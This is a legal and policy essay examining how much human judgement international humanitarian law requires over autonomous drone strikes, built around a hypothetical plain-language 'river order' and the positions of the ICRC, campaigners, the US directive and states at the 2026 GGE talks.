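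The order doesn't cover what happens if the link fails. Where supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC wants an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon. It traces this idea to a 1907 convention that required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Finland told the GGE that a weapon's own software can abort an attack after direct human control has ended. The ICRC accepts that such features can help, but not that they alone satisfy the duty of precaution. If piloted drones would endanger civilians less, the law might require the army to use them instead.

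The software could be the largest obstacle. The position paper lists weapons that incorporate machine learning, along with some swarms, as likely to have unpredictable effects. A language model that reassigns a group of drones during a mission comes close to both descriptions. Read literally, the list makes almost any system for goal-level tasking suspect, however small the area it operates in. But the paper's reasoning concerns systems that are opaque, keep changing after activation or develop unexpected group behaviour. A system whose models stay fixed, and which engineers have tested thoroughly in similar conditions, might escape the ban. This narrower reading fits the ICRC's argument better, because that argument depends on whether the user can anticipate the effects.

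### Judging a set of strikes

One could object that this amounts to judgement over a mission rather than over each attack. The ICRC may count eight attacks under the river order, but the operator made one judgement and knew no more about the fifth vehicle than about the first. Israel told the GGE that people might exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters and mission planning, and it objected to wording that might require a human determination in each specific use. If the ICRC allows people to judge a whole type of target in advance, its position seems close to Israel's.

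The best reply relies on the word "all" in the ICRC's standard. Someone who judges only the mission can weigh good strikes against bad ones, and might accept an order that will probably destroy seven tanks and one tractor. Under the ICRC's standard, a single unlawful strike that the operator could reasonably foresee rules out the order as it stands, however useful the other seven would be. The operator therefore has to ask, for example, whether a tank could stop beside a bus, and if it could, must change the order or not give it.

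Seeing the individual target adds nothing when the possible strikes are alike in everything that affects their lawfulness, because a judgement about the type then covers each of them. For example, a captain defending a ship against missiles over empty sea would learn little of legal importance from knowing which of three missiles the gun will hit first. The possible strikes at the river are not alike in this way, because civilians may be near one vehicle and not another. The limits are meant to remove such differences before the operator has to judge.

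The reply is weaker on proportionality, because the military gain also varies. Destroying a tank as it leads an assault across the river gains more than destroying the same model after the assault has failed. The ICRC lets commanders assess a strike's gain in light of the whole attack when the strikes belong together, such as when several weapons hit the radars of one air-defence system. Eight strikes on one column during a crossing might qualify, but eight on vehicles that arrive separately probably would not, and the operator would then have to weigh each one without knowing how the battle would stand at the time. The operator would have nothing to weigh if the strikes could not harm civilians or civilian objects, so the ICRC's reply relies heavily on keeping civilians away, which is one of the rules it proposes as new law.

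The standard is also somewhat unclear about how certain the operator must be. Ensuring that every possible strike "will comply" sounds like a guarantee, which no artillery officer could give either. But the paper also refers to a "reasonable degree of certainty" and to reasonably foreseeable changes, and Singapore reminded the GGE that the law doesn't require perfect prediction. The milder reading is more plausible, but the river order as worded still fails it, because a bus leaving a village close to a battle is easy to foresee.

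## The view that a person must know the target and its surroundings

Under the ICRC's test, an operator can judge a whole set of possible strikes from a map. Some scholars and campaigners want more, but disagree about how much. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics. They hold that a person must deliberate on each target with current knowledge of the scene. The campaign group Article 36, its director Richard Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff hold that a person must control each attack. They would limit the attack in time and space, but wouldn't require the person to see every object it hits. Both camps use the slogan "meaningful human control", which makes it easy to miss how much they differ.

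### Where the slogan came from

The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" goes back to Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a response to British military doctrine. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence had imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises any attack. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered this entirely legal if the system had properly assessed the legal principles. The river order also lets a weapon fire based on its own sensors, without a supervisor authorising each attack.

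British ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. The group Article 36 replied that a human sets some parameters for any conceivable weapon, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". It wanted operators and planners to have information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A human would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people responsible would have to answer for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) added that control must mean more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

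The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* says people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", which is the most direct statement of the contrast with ordering weapons by goal. Article 36 conceded in 2013 that existing law did not explicitly require this, and called for a treaty that would. The ICRC, by contrast, derives its test from existing law.

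### Deliberation on each target

Asaro's *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) compares the decision to kill with a court's judgment. A court can't delegate its verdict to an automatic process, however accurate, because justice requires a person to consider the case. Asaro argues that the authority to kill can't be delegated either. The human involved must also have training, information and time to think, and must be accountable for the decision.

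Sharkey ranks human control in five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software picks the target and a person has a short time to veto the strike.
5. Software picks the target and strikes without human involvement.

Sharkey accepts the top level, and also accepts a choice from a list if the person has the means to deliberate. He does not accept a person simply approving the software's choice, because people tend to go along with what a machine proposes. ICRAC has urged similar conditions on governments, saying that the commander should be aware of the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, think actively about the target and the likely harm, and be able to abort quickly.

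The river order fails this test because the operator knows nothing about the vehicle that arrives after forty minutes and has at best a few seconds to veto the strike while the link is up. The army could have the drones send pictures and wait for a decision on each vehicle, but the spoken goal would then direct only the search. Under this version of the stricter view, the army could in effect use goal-level tasking for reconnaissance but not for strikes.

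This view is strongest in cases like a tank beside a bus, where someone studying the camera picture has a good chance of noticing the bus even if the order didn't mention it. But looking at a target doesn't guarantee a sound judgement. In August 2021, American personnel followed a car through Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike on it killed ten civilians.

Sri Lanka came closest to this version in the GGE. According to a United Nations transcript from 1 September 2026, its delegate objected to a draft that let people exercise control "directly or indirectly". The delegate argued that "indirect" control would permit attacks without real-time human supervision, and that machines can't do the reasoning needed to weigh proportionality and recognise surrender. Sri Lanka still acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts at a compromise.

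### Control of each attack

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes argue that IHL treats the attack as the unit to which people must apply legal judgement. A machine should therefore not go from one attack to the next without a person making a new judgement. If a state could call a whole operation one attack, the law would require much less of people without any change to its wording.

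Suppose a commander orders drones to clear a province of enemy armour within a month. If the whole operation counts as a single attack, someone weighs the month's expected civilian deaths against the defeat of an entire armoured force. Deaths that nobody could justify to destroy one troop carrier would look small beside that gain. Dividing the month into separate attacks means someone must justify the expected deaths in each one.

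This view is hard to apply because Additional Protocol I sets no maximum size for an attack, and armies have long treated a bombardment by many guns as one attack. The advocacy group Article 36 accepted in 2013 that an attack may include several target objects. It set the limit at a system carrying out multiple attacks that each need "specific timely consideration" of the target, context and expected effects. That test is usable but leaves much open to dispute. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* still asked the British government to explain what autonomy meant for the concept of an "individual attack".

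If six tanks drive towards the northern bridge in a column and the drones hit four of them within three minutes, an operator who had seen reports of the column could plausibly treat this as one attack. Suppose that an hour later a lone troop carrier reaches the southern bridge, just as families are leaving the village. The target, the surroundings and the danger to civilians have all changed, yet the order lets the drones strike without a new human judgement. The order therefore fails this test too, but it is easier to repair. It could expire ten minutes after the first strike, and the operator could renew it after checking the area, without having to see each tank.

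Article 36's position once seemed closer to Asaro's. One of its statements called for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack", and its 2013 demand for the reason behind each suggested target is hard to meet without examining each one. In its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), the group accepted that sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of an autonomous weapon's strike. It wanted to ban such weapons if they target people or don't allow meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest by limiting target types, duration, area, scale and the number of engagements. This is now fairly close to the ICRC's position.

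### A decision about the person who dies

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, brought the moral argument to the UN in a 2013 report as its Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. He later wrote that a weapon programmed in advance to use force reduces its victims to objects, because no one considers whether there is an alternative. Asaro reaches much the same conclusion from the right to life. He argues that a killing without a considered human decision is arbitrary, even if a human would have made the same choice.

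The argument depends on three claims: that respect for a person requires somebody to weigh the reasons for killing them, that software applies criteria and cannot weigh reasons in the relevant sense, and that the person who chose the criteria considered a type of target but never the individual victim. Article 36 made a related point about the law in 2013. It argued that the rule against excessive civilian harm calls for moral judgement because no formula fixes how much harm is excessive, and that such rules keep their force because people who could break them choose to comply.

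Most killing in war falls short of this standard. An artillery crew shelling a trench doesn't know who is in it, and nobody weighs the reasons for killing each soldier there. If dignity requires a decision about every person, both artillery and autonomous weapons violate it. A defender of the argument can answer that the gunners' commander decides to fire on that trench at that moment, and can stop if a white flag goes up. This is a real difference from the river order, but the commander's decision is about a place and a moment, so the answer supports human control of each attack better than deliberation on each person.

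The argument is strongest against weapons that recognise people. In 2024, Article 36 called it "an affront to human dignity" to reduce people to objects for a weapon to sense. Human Rights Watch told the GGE's Chair in January 2026 that the loss of dignity was one reason to prohibit systems that target people. The river order names vehicles, but tanks have crews, who die without anyone having decided about them in particular. Heyns's reasoning seems to cover them. Campaigners who apply that reasoning only to target profiles of people could say that the weapon classifies only the vehicle, but that distinction would matter little to the crew.

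### Weapons that have to react in seconds

The automatic guns that navies have used since the 1980s may have only seconds to stop a missile, which is too little time for the crew to deliberate. If a person must deliberate on every target, these guns are unacceptable and the sailors they protect must go without them. Few people would accept that, so this is the most damaging objection to Asaro and Sharkey's version of the view.

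Sharkey replies by treating such weapons as a separate class. They intercept objects like shells and missiles, they operate where civilians face little risk, and a person supervises them and can shut them down. An incoming missile has no dignity and can't surrender, so deliberating on each one would add very little.

This is a good reply, but it means accepting that deliberation on each target isn't always necessary, if a captain can settle everything that matters by choosing when and where to switch the gun on. The argument against the river order then has to rest on the people in the vehicles and the civilians nearby. An army could also press to widen the exception from missiles to the drones attacking a base, and then to the trucks that launch them. Article 36 warned of such a "slippery slope" in 2013. It noted that the case for existing automatic weapons depends on the operator understanding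 the sensor and controlling where and for how long it runs, and that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those controls must be.

The objection only slightly weakens Roff and Moyes's version of the view, because several missiles fired at one ship can count as a single attack with several target objects, and the captain who switches on the gun knows the surrounding sea.

### Ireland's proposal

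The same dispute came up in the GGE on 1 September 2026, over a sentence Ireland proposed. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, Ireland accepted indirect control and did not ask for constant direct control. But people would have to keep the judgement needed to determine that a weapon's effects will comply with IHL, and to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation".

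Ireland wanted to prevent a single determination before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely. Its delegate explained that the longer a system runs, the more time passes between a person's judgement and the use of force. Mexico and Brazil welcomed the proposal. Austria also saw merit in it and said that it could not accept any wording that made a one-off authorisation sufficient.

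Singapore objected that the sentence implied constant human control, which contradicts autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Germany found the proposal simpler than the Chair's text but wanted to cut the words "throughout the operation of the system". Finland agreed with the cut, pointing out that every weapon has a point of no return.

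Norway answered Singapore that afternoon. On its reading, if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that time. Norway offered to add a reference to reassessment when circumstances change. This meets most of Singapore's objection. An officer can switch off an air-defence system during the hours it stands ready, even though nobody can recall a shell already in flight. Ireland probably meant something similar, since it said existing practice meets its standard, but its sentence did not distinguish between the seconds of an interception and the hours of an operation.

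Under Norway's addition, the bus's arrival would require a reassessment. The operator would have to learn about the bus and be able to hold back the drones, which is impossible while the enemy is jamming the link. An order could have the drones hold fire whenever they lose contact, but then the army couldn't attack with them during jamming.

The United States acknowledged Ireland's concern about delay and suggested measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". If communications were jammed, that duty could lapse just when the operator had lost track of events. The adopted report also requires systems to be stoppable only "where feasible", so on this point it is closer to the American suggestion than to the Irish one.

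The underlying disagreement was about whether care is enough. In March, the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan replied in September that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. A careful commander may still be unable to restrain the weapon.

Bangladesh supported the general direction of the Chair's text but warned that indirect control must not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". It wanted judgement to remain meaningful in relation to the circumstances in which force is applied. Physical distance is unlikely to be the problem, since drone pilots often sit far from their targets. Involvement would be procedural, for example, if an operator approved the river plan because every field on the screen was filled in, without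 asking who uses the road from the village.

### The fight over limiting engagements

Before the September session debated human control, the Chair removed the December 2025 draft's limit on how many engagements a system could carry out autonomously. The Chair explained that there was no consensus on the limit and that the text already limited the "scale" of an operation.

Türkiye, Italy, Czechia, Spain, South Korea and Germany supported the deletion. Türkiye said that fixing the number in advance isn't practicable in operations with many coordinated platforms. Czechia gave the example of defending against many incoming threats, which may take many engagements in a very short time. Italy feared that a limit would lead to a proliferation of systems, presumably because an army allowed five strikes per drone can send more drones.

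Italy's point is an argument against a limit on each machine, but a limit on each order, like the one at the river, would cover the whole group however many drones the army sent. Czechia is right that the number of strikes has little bearing on legality, since fifty strikes can all be lawful while a single one is not. However, a commander defending a ship could set a high limit, and the December draft didn't specify a number.

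Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Mexico and Nigeria wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements, as did Human Rights Watch in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Egypt called it one of the few safeguards in the text that could be quantified and verified. Portugal thought the number of engagements was relevant to how serious a violation is. Stop Killer Robots said that a system able to carry out unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. The public summary of the adopted report mentions no such limit, so they appear not to have succeeded.

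For those who want a person to control each attack, a limit matters most if reaching it returns the decision to the operator. Norway had this in mind when it spoke of fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes. The river order's cap of eight munitions limits the total damage, but the drones can use all eight, on eight different vehicles, before anyone has to look at the river again.

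## The view that setting goals and limits is judgement enough

People chose the two hours, the box and the cap of eight munitions in the river order. Several governments with advanced armed forces hold that careful decisions like these, made before the weapon sets off, can supply all the judgement the law requires, without anyone having to look at each vehicle.

The best argument for this view is that an operator can apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions to a stretch of river as well as to a single tank, and may apply them better in advance. Before the mission, the operator has time to read reconnaissance reports, consult a lawyer and move the attack area away from a road. Someone watching a camera picture may have only a few seconds and be strongly tempted to accept whatever the software proposes. On this view, software that stays within well-chosen limits carries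 out the operator's decision, much as a fuse set to burst at a certain height carries out the gunner's.

The case depends heavily on the limits being well chosen. They are only as good as somebody's understanding of what could happen inside them.

### What six governments said in September 2026

The GGE spent 1 September on its draft paragraphs about control and judgement. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Türkiye, Singapore and Canada all accepted that people may control a weapon indirectly but disagreed about what a person still has to decide.

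According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, the United States said that control and human judgement help armed forces comply with the law but are not themselves "legal rules or standards". It objected to the Chair's condition that people must determine that using a weapon will comply with international humanitarian law. In its view, existing law doesn't require a specific determination of compliance, and making one isn't always feasible. It accepted that people must work out what the rules require and give effect to their judgements, including through measures they take before using the weapon.

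In the afternoon the Americans were more demanding. According to the United Nations transcript, they consider three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, including civilian deaths and injuries, and steps to limit civilian harm. They also thought one of the Chair's phrases too weak, because it required only that people be able to limit a weapon's effects. Feasibility would affect how thorough each measure is, so an officer with ten minutes could make a rougher assessment than one with a day.

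It is hard to see how an officer could assess the expected deaths and decide to go ahead without forming a view on whether the attack was lawful. The American objection makes more sense as an objection to a formal finding, or to a separate finding for every strike.

Israel objected to requiring a human determination, which it thought contradicted the idea of indirect control. It also wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome instead of the process for reaching it, and proposed allowing indirect control "provided that the use of laws will comply with applicable IHL" ("laws" is the transcript's rendering of LAWS).

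This doesn't work well for proportionality, which depends on what the attacker expected, because Israel's wording doesn't require anyone to have expected anything. An attack that kills no civilians can be unlawful if the commander expected it to kill fifty for a trivial gain, and even many civilian deaths may not make an attack unlawful if nobody could have foreseen them.

The United Kingdom distinguished more carefully between judgement and control. It said that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and military advantage, and that armed forces carry out those judgements through "measures of control". These measures apply to the weapon and to how and where it is used, and can be taken at any stage of its life. When Portugal argued that control must be human, the British delegate replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a lawful attack may need, and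 warned against focusing on a single point in the weapon's life cycle. On the British view, a geographical limit built into the software can count as control, but a person must make the judgement behind it.

Canada was closer to the critics. It preferred the older phrase, "human judgement and control", and would give it up only if the draft kept the sentence on what people must determine. The United States and Israel wanted to change that sentence. Canada described judgement as people working out which actions are necessary for an attack's anticipated effects to comply with the law. People could take those actions before or during the attack, and no fixed list would apply every time.

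Türkiye said that state practice on autonomous weapons is still forming, whereas a customary rule needs consistent practice and a belief among states that the law requires it. It supported human control as a policy, but wanted systems cut off from their operators by jamming to keep enough autonomy to finish a mission and defend themselves. Singapore wanted the text to refer to "anticipated" effects, and cited ICRC commentaries under which lawyers assess a weapon by its normal, intended or expected use.

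Czechia gave the clearest account of how advance judgement would work. People could exercise it during legal review and testing, and then by defining the weapon's purpose, target profile, area, duration and conditions for activation and termination. But it added that people may not transfer legal judgement to another autonomous system. A machine may classify objects by criteria that people have set, but people must decide when a category of target may be attacked.

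That condition matters for goal-level tasking because some of the language model's interpretations might well involve legal judgement, such as whether "stop" permits destroying vehicles that have already turned back. An operator could meet Czechia's condition by checking and confirming those interpretations on the screen.

### The American standard in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has had a written standard for autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies before the 2023 revision, explained that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons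 nor requires a "human in the loop", and the revision changed neither point.

The Pentagon has never formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States said in 2016 that it had left the term vague on purpose, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. The article lists the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail among the relevant factors. A flexible standard suits a policy that covers both ship defences and drone swarms, but it makes it hard to show that any particular order falls short.

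Other parts of the directive are more definite. A system must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The display must clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

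The river order fits this scheme fairly well. It sets a time and an area, and drones that couldn't keep to them would have to stop or request human input. But a strike on the tank beside the bus would fall within both limits, so this safeguard wouldn't make the drones request human input.

Senior Pentagon officials would also have to approve the system. Three must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against very fast or numerous attacks. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect deployed drones. A group of drones hunting armour along a river would probably not qualify for either exemption.

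Plain-language orders complicate this review. An approved weapon needs new approval if its intended missions, target sets or operating environments change substantially, and the Pentagon's ethical principles call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses", tested within those uses. An operator who can request anything in a sentence can order a mission that the officials never considered. The software could reject orders outside the approved range, but developers would then have to define that range in advance and give up some of the flexibility that makes such orders attractive.

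The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, required the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year, partly to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. No updated text appears to have been published, so the 2023 wording remains the best public guide.

Some members of Congress had worried that a fast revision would weaken the standard. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter on 12 June what would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

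The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished a draft defence bill two days before the letter. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make the phrase more specific. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The requirement for a way to intervene is stricter than the position of American diplomats in Geneva, who said that intervening in a system's operation is sometimes not feasible. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association was unsure whether the Senate draft would pass Congress.

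### Weapons that already find their own targets

The United States told the GGE that designers have built automated measures of control into weapons "for decades". If the law required a person to choose every object a weapon hits, many navies would have been breaking it since the 1980s.

The Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun that defends ships, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. Some artillery shells release submunitions over an area chosen by the gunner. As they fall, the submunitions scan the ground and fire at a vehicle that matches their sensors' criteria. Homing torpedoes can also search for a ship after launch.

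Israel's Harpy drone is a closer parallel to the river order. Since the early 1990s, it has been able to find enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them. Its user can send it to look for a type of target without knowing which radar it will strike. Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

These examples are strong evidence against a general rule that a person must select each target, but they don't show that people may leave every kind of search to a machine. As Sari notes, states have so far used such systems mainly against objects that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. The submunition searches for seconds over ground where somebody has usually reported enemy vehicles, while the river drones would search for two hours beside an inhabited village.

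The Harpy can search for much longer than a falling submunition, but few civilian objects emit a signal like a military radar's. Even so, the signal doesn't show who lives next to the antenna. The Harpy's users therefore have the same problem as the operator at the river, and must address it by choosing where to send the drone. The Harpy's long service shows that at least one state accepts this method, but not that a particular attack was lawful or that the method would be lawful near a village.

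American policy also treats defensive and offensive weapons differently. Directive 3000.09 exempts weapons like the Phalanx from its special senior review, but wouldn't exempt an autonomous weapon sent to hunt tanks. Just Security takes the directive to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon has never said so directly.

Recent practice elsewhere is mixed. The Altius, a drone made by the American defence company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to strike. In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, as an autonomous weapon, and it can reportedly select and strike targets without an operator.

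Türkiye's point that practice is still forming therefore also weakens the permissive view. If practice is too unsettled to establish a duty of human control, it is also too unsettled to establish that states consider orders like the one at the river lawful. A government can still argue that such orders comply with the existing rules on attacks, without relying on a custom that permits them. But it has to show this for the river order specifically, and examples involving ships at sea won't be enough.

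### Judgement spread across a targeting process

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces plan strikes, argues that debates about human control focus too much on the moment of firing. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates at night may not see the target and may know little about it. But by then analysts have studied the target, lawyers have advised on it, planners have chosen the bomb, and a commander has approved the strike. Someone who looked only at the pilot would miss the judgement these people had already exercised.

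Military doctrine supports this view. Sari describes how NATO staff plan attacks on known targets in six phases. They start with a list of possible targets and narrow the list by operational, legal and other criteria until commanders approve some targets for attack. Selecting a target in this sense is a long process, and even an autonomous weapon performs only some of the last steps.

Many people would also contribute to the river order. Engineers would build and test the target profile, a legal adviser would review the weapon, senior officers would set the rules for its use, and the operator would draw the box. Britain is right to count this work, because a well-tested profile may prevent more mistakes than a tired operator who can veto an attack.

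But the pilot's coordinates identify one building that people have examined. At the river, people narrow the candidates only as far as "armoured vehicles" inside a box, and a drone picks the target from among them. Ekelhof's argument shows that the person who fires doesn't have to be the one who judges the target, but it doesn't show that an attack can go ahead without anyone judging the target.

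Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status and identifying the particular object being attacked. People can do much of the first three beforehand. Engineers can measure how often the sensor confuses tractors with tanks, and a lawyer can decide that tanks are military objectives. But nobody can establish in advance which vehicle will arrive after forty minutes. Sari concludes that because the duty applies to the actual object, people can't fully discharge it when they activate the weapon. This is also a problem for the ICRC, which expects users to complete their legal assessment before activation.

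Spreading judgement across many people also makes gaps easier to overlook. The engineer may assume that the army will use the drones away from civilians, the operator that the profile excludes armoured ambulances, and the legal adviser that somebody will be watching. Each has done a reasonable job, yet none has considered what happens if a bus is beside a tank. A process can provide judgement over an attack only if someone in it considers the facts that determine whether that attack is lawful.

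### Orders to human subordinates

Commanders have long given human units a purpose and left them to choose the method. American and British forces call this mission command. A brigade commander might tell a company to stop enemy armour from crossing between two bridges until dusk, and to keep its fire away from the village. This wording is almost the same as the river order's, and few people would say the commander failed to exercise judgement by not picking out each tank. The British delegate in Geneva touched on this comparison, saying that "control and human judgement" better reflects how states control both their armed forces and the capabilities those forces use.

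The comparison looks less favourable once the company carries out its order. The company commander places anti-tank teams along the bank and puts a lieutenant in charge of the southern bridge. When the tank stops beside the bus, the lieutenant can wait for the bus to move, fire from another angle or call for instructions, so the brigade commander's order didn't have to cover this situation. The lieutenant decides whether to attack and so has legal duties of their own, and like any soldier must refuse plainly unlawful orders.

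The brigade commander can give a broad order partly because other people will make the remaining judgements. When drones receive the same order, a score above a threshold replaces the lieutenant's judgement. Mission command therefore shows only that a goal and limits can be enough when people further down the chain of command will judge each attack.

A defender could reply that the law doesn't always require this judgement at such a low rank. When Switzerland ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the duties in Article 57(2) bound only commanders at battalion level or above, a reservation it kept until 2005. But a more senior commander would still have to judge the attack, probably with reports from the river.

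Some human subordinates don't judge targets either. A rocket crew may receive coordinates without knowing what is there. But someone else has usually chosen that place because of what they know about it. Landmines are an exception, and states decided they needed special treaties to deal with them.

A more promising reply is that the software could do some of what the lieutenant does. A drone that can recognise a tank may also recognise a bus. The operator could tell it to hold fire whenever an unarmoured vehicle or a person on foot is within 100 metres of the target. The drone would then apply a limit set by a person, which Czechia's position allows. If the operator instead told it to avoid "excessive" civilian harm, the software itself would have to weigh lives against military gain, which Czechia's position rules out. Even the first instruction helps only with dangers that somebody has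 thought of, and a lieutenant can notice others.

### The machine as a weapon and the commander as the attacker

Supporters of the permissive view can drop the comparison with troops and say that a drone is a weapon rather than a subordinate, and that the commander who uses it is the attacker. They can argue that nobody asks whether a torpedo exercised judgement, so it shouldn't matter that no lieutenant stands between the operator and the drone.

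This reply is legally sound. Sari explains that autonomous weapon systems apply force directly, so the rules on weapons cover them. The United States told the GGE that any use of them will necessarily be an attack under IHL. The reply also keeps human duties with people, as the ICRC wants.

The rule that a weapon needs no judgement of its own makes the operator's task harder. A commander who sends a company to the river can leave questions about individual attacks to the lieutenant, but a commander who launches a weapon can't leave any legal question to it. The commander must settle those questions in advance, set limits that stop them from arising, or keep a person in contact who can decide later. An operator therefore can't rely on this rule and also claim the freedom of someone commanding troops.

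The permissive view then comes much closer to the ICRC's, but they still differ on how much risk of an unlawful strike the operator may accept and whether civilians may be present at all.

There is also some doubt about what counts as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. If governments accepted this, their legal reviews would have to examine both the drones and the language model that interprets "stop". That seems right for goal-level tasking, because misinterpreting the goal could send reliable drones after the wrong targets.

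Responsibility also changes when drones replace troops. A commander of troops can be liable for crimes that subordinates commit if the commander knew, or had reason to know, about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This form of liability doesn't cover drones, because a drone can't commit a crime. A person who launches drones must instead answer directly, as the attacker. This is stricter in one respect, since the operator can't blame a subordinate for the strike.

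Convicting anyone may still be difficult. Sri Lanka told the GGE that war crimes depend on intent and knowledge, and that courts would struggle to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure if control had become a purely technical exercise. Suppose a drone hits a tractor because the engineers set the threshold too low. The operator didn't know about the threshold and the engineers didn't launch the attack, so quite possibly neither committed a war crime. The state would still be responsible for what its armed forces did.

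A soldier who honestly mistakes a tractor for a tank normally commits no war crime either. But investigators can ask the soldier what was visible and why it looked like a tank. With drones they would depend on stored data, so the record-keeping requirement in the Senate draft could matter more in practice than another general statement about human responsibility.

In a case described in Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the swarm hunts them individually and violates the law. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. If the drones are weapons and the commander is the attacker, the commander should at least have to explain why the order allowed for this. Tanks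 often scatter under threat, so it wasn't a remote possibility.

### How the river order fares

Under the permissive view, the river order is acceptable in form because it names a type of military target and sets limits in advance. Whether the operator has exercised enough judgement depends on work that doesn't appear in the order.

The United States considers three measures always necessary. The order can easily meet the requirement for a chain of command, and the distance it sets from the village and its cap on munitions go some way to limiting civilian harm. But it contains no sign that anyone has assessed the expected effects on civilians. For that, the operator would need to know who uses the road, whether families are likely to leave during the fighting, and how large an area each munition endangers. The operator would need much the same information to meet the British and Canadian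 positions, because both tie judgement to expected effects.

If reconnaissance showed that the villagers had left two days earlier, with only an occasional car since, an operator could reasonably judge that the expected harm was small compared with the benefit of stopping an armoured crossing. The order would be acceptable under the American, British and Canadian views. The ICRC would probably still reject it, because a civilian car could foreseeably come close to a tank. If the village is still inhabited, the order is unacceptable even under those more permissive views, because it does nothing to protect people fleeing along the road.

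Adding the 100-metre rule for unarmoured vehicles and people on foot could fix the order, if tests showed that the drones could reliably detect both in the conditions at the river. The army would have to forgo some targets, and an enemy who learned of the rule might drive tanks close to civilian traffic.

An order that states only the desired effect, such as keeping the enemy on the far bank, would be much harder to defend. The operator couldn't assess the expected harm without knowing whether the system would attack tanks, a bridge or a fuel depot. The software would choose among them, and Czechia wants people to make that kind of legal decision.

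## When a target counts as chosen by a person

Supporters and critics of the river order agree that a person must judge the attack, but they often disagree about whether "the attack" means the whole two-hour operation or the strike on each vehicle.

They also disagree about when a person has chosen the target. Under the definition in the GGE's 2026 report, a weapon is not autonomous if people have "determined" what it will hit. How precisely they must determine this was in dispute until the last evening of the talks.

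### Counting the attacks at the river

Suppose four tanks in a column reach the northern bridge after 40 minutes, and the drones use one munition on each. At 70 minutes, two drones hit a troop carrier at the southern bridge at the same moment. Single tanks arrive at 90 and 110 minutes, and the drones use one munition on each. They have now used all eight munitions on seven vehicles, in four separate episodes.

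| What counts as one attack | Number of attacks | When they begin |
|---|---|---|
| The whole operation | 1 | At activation |
| Each episode | 4 | When the vehicles come into danger |
| Each object the system selects and strikes | 7 | At activation or at the strike, depending on the author |
| Each firing | 8 | At each firing |

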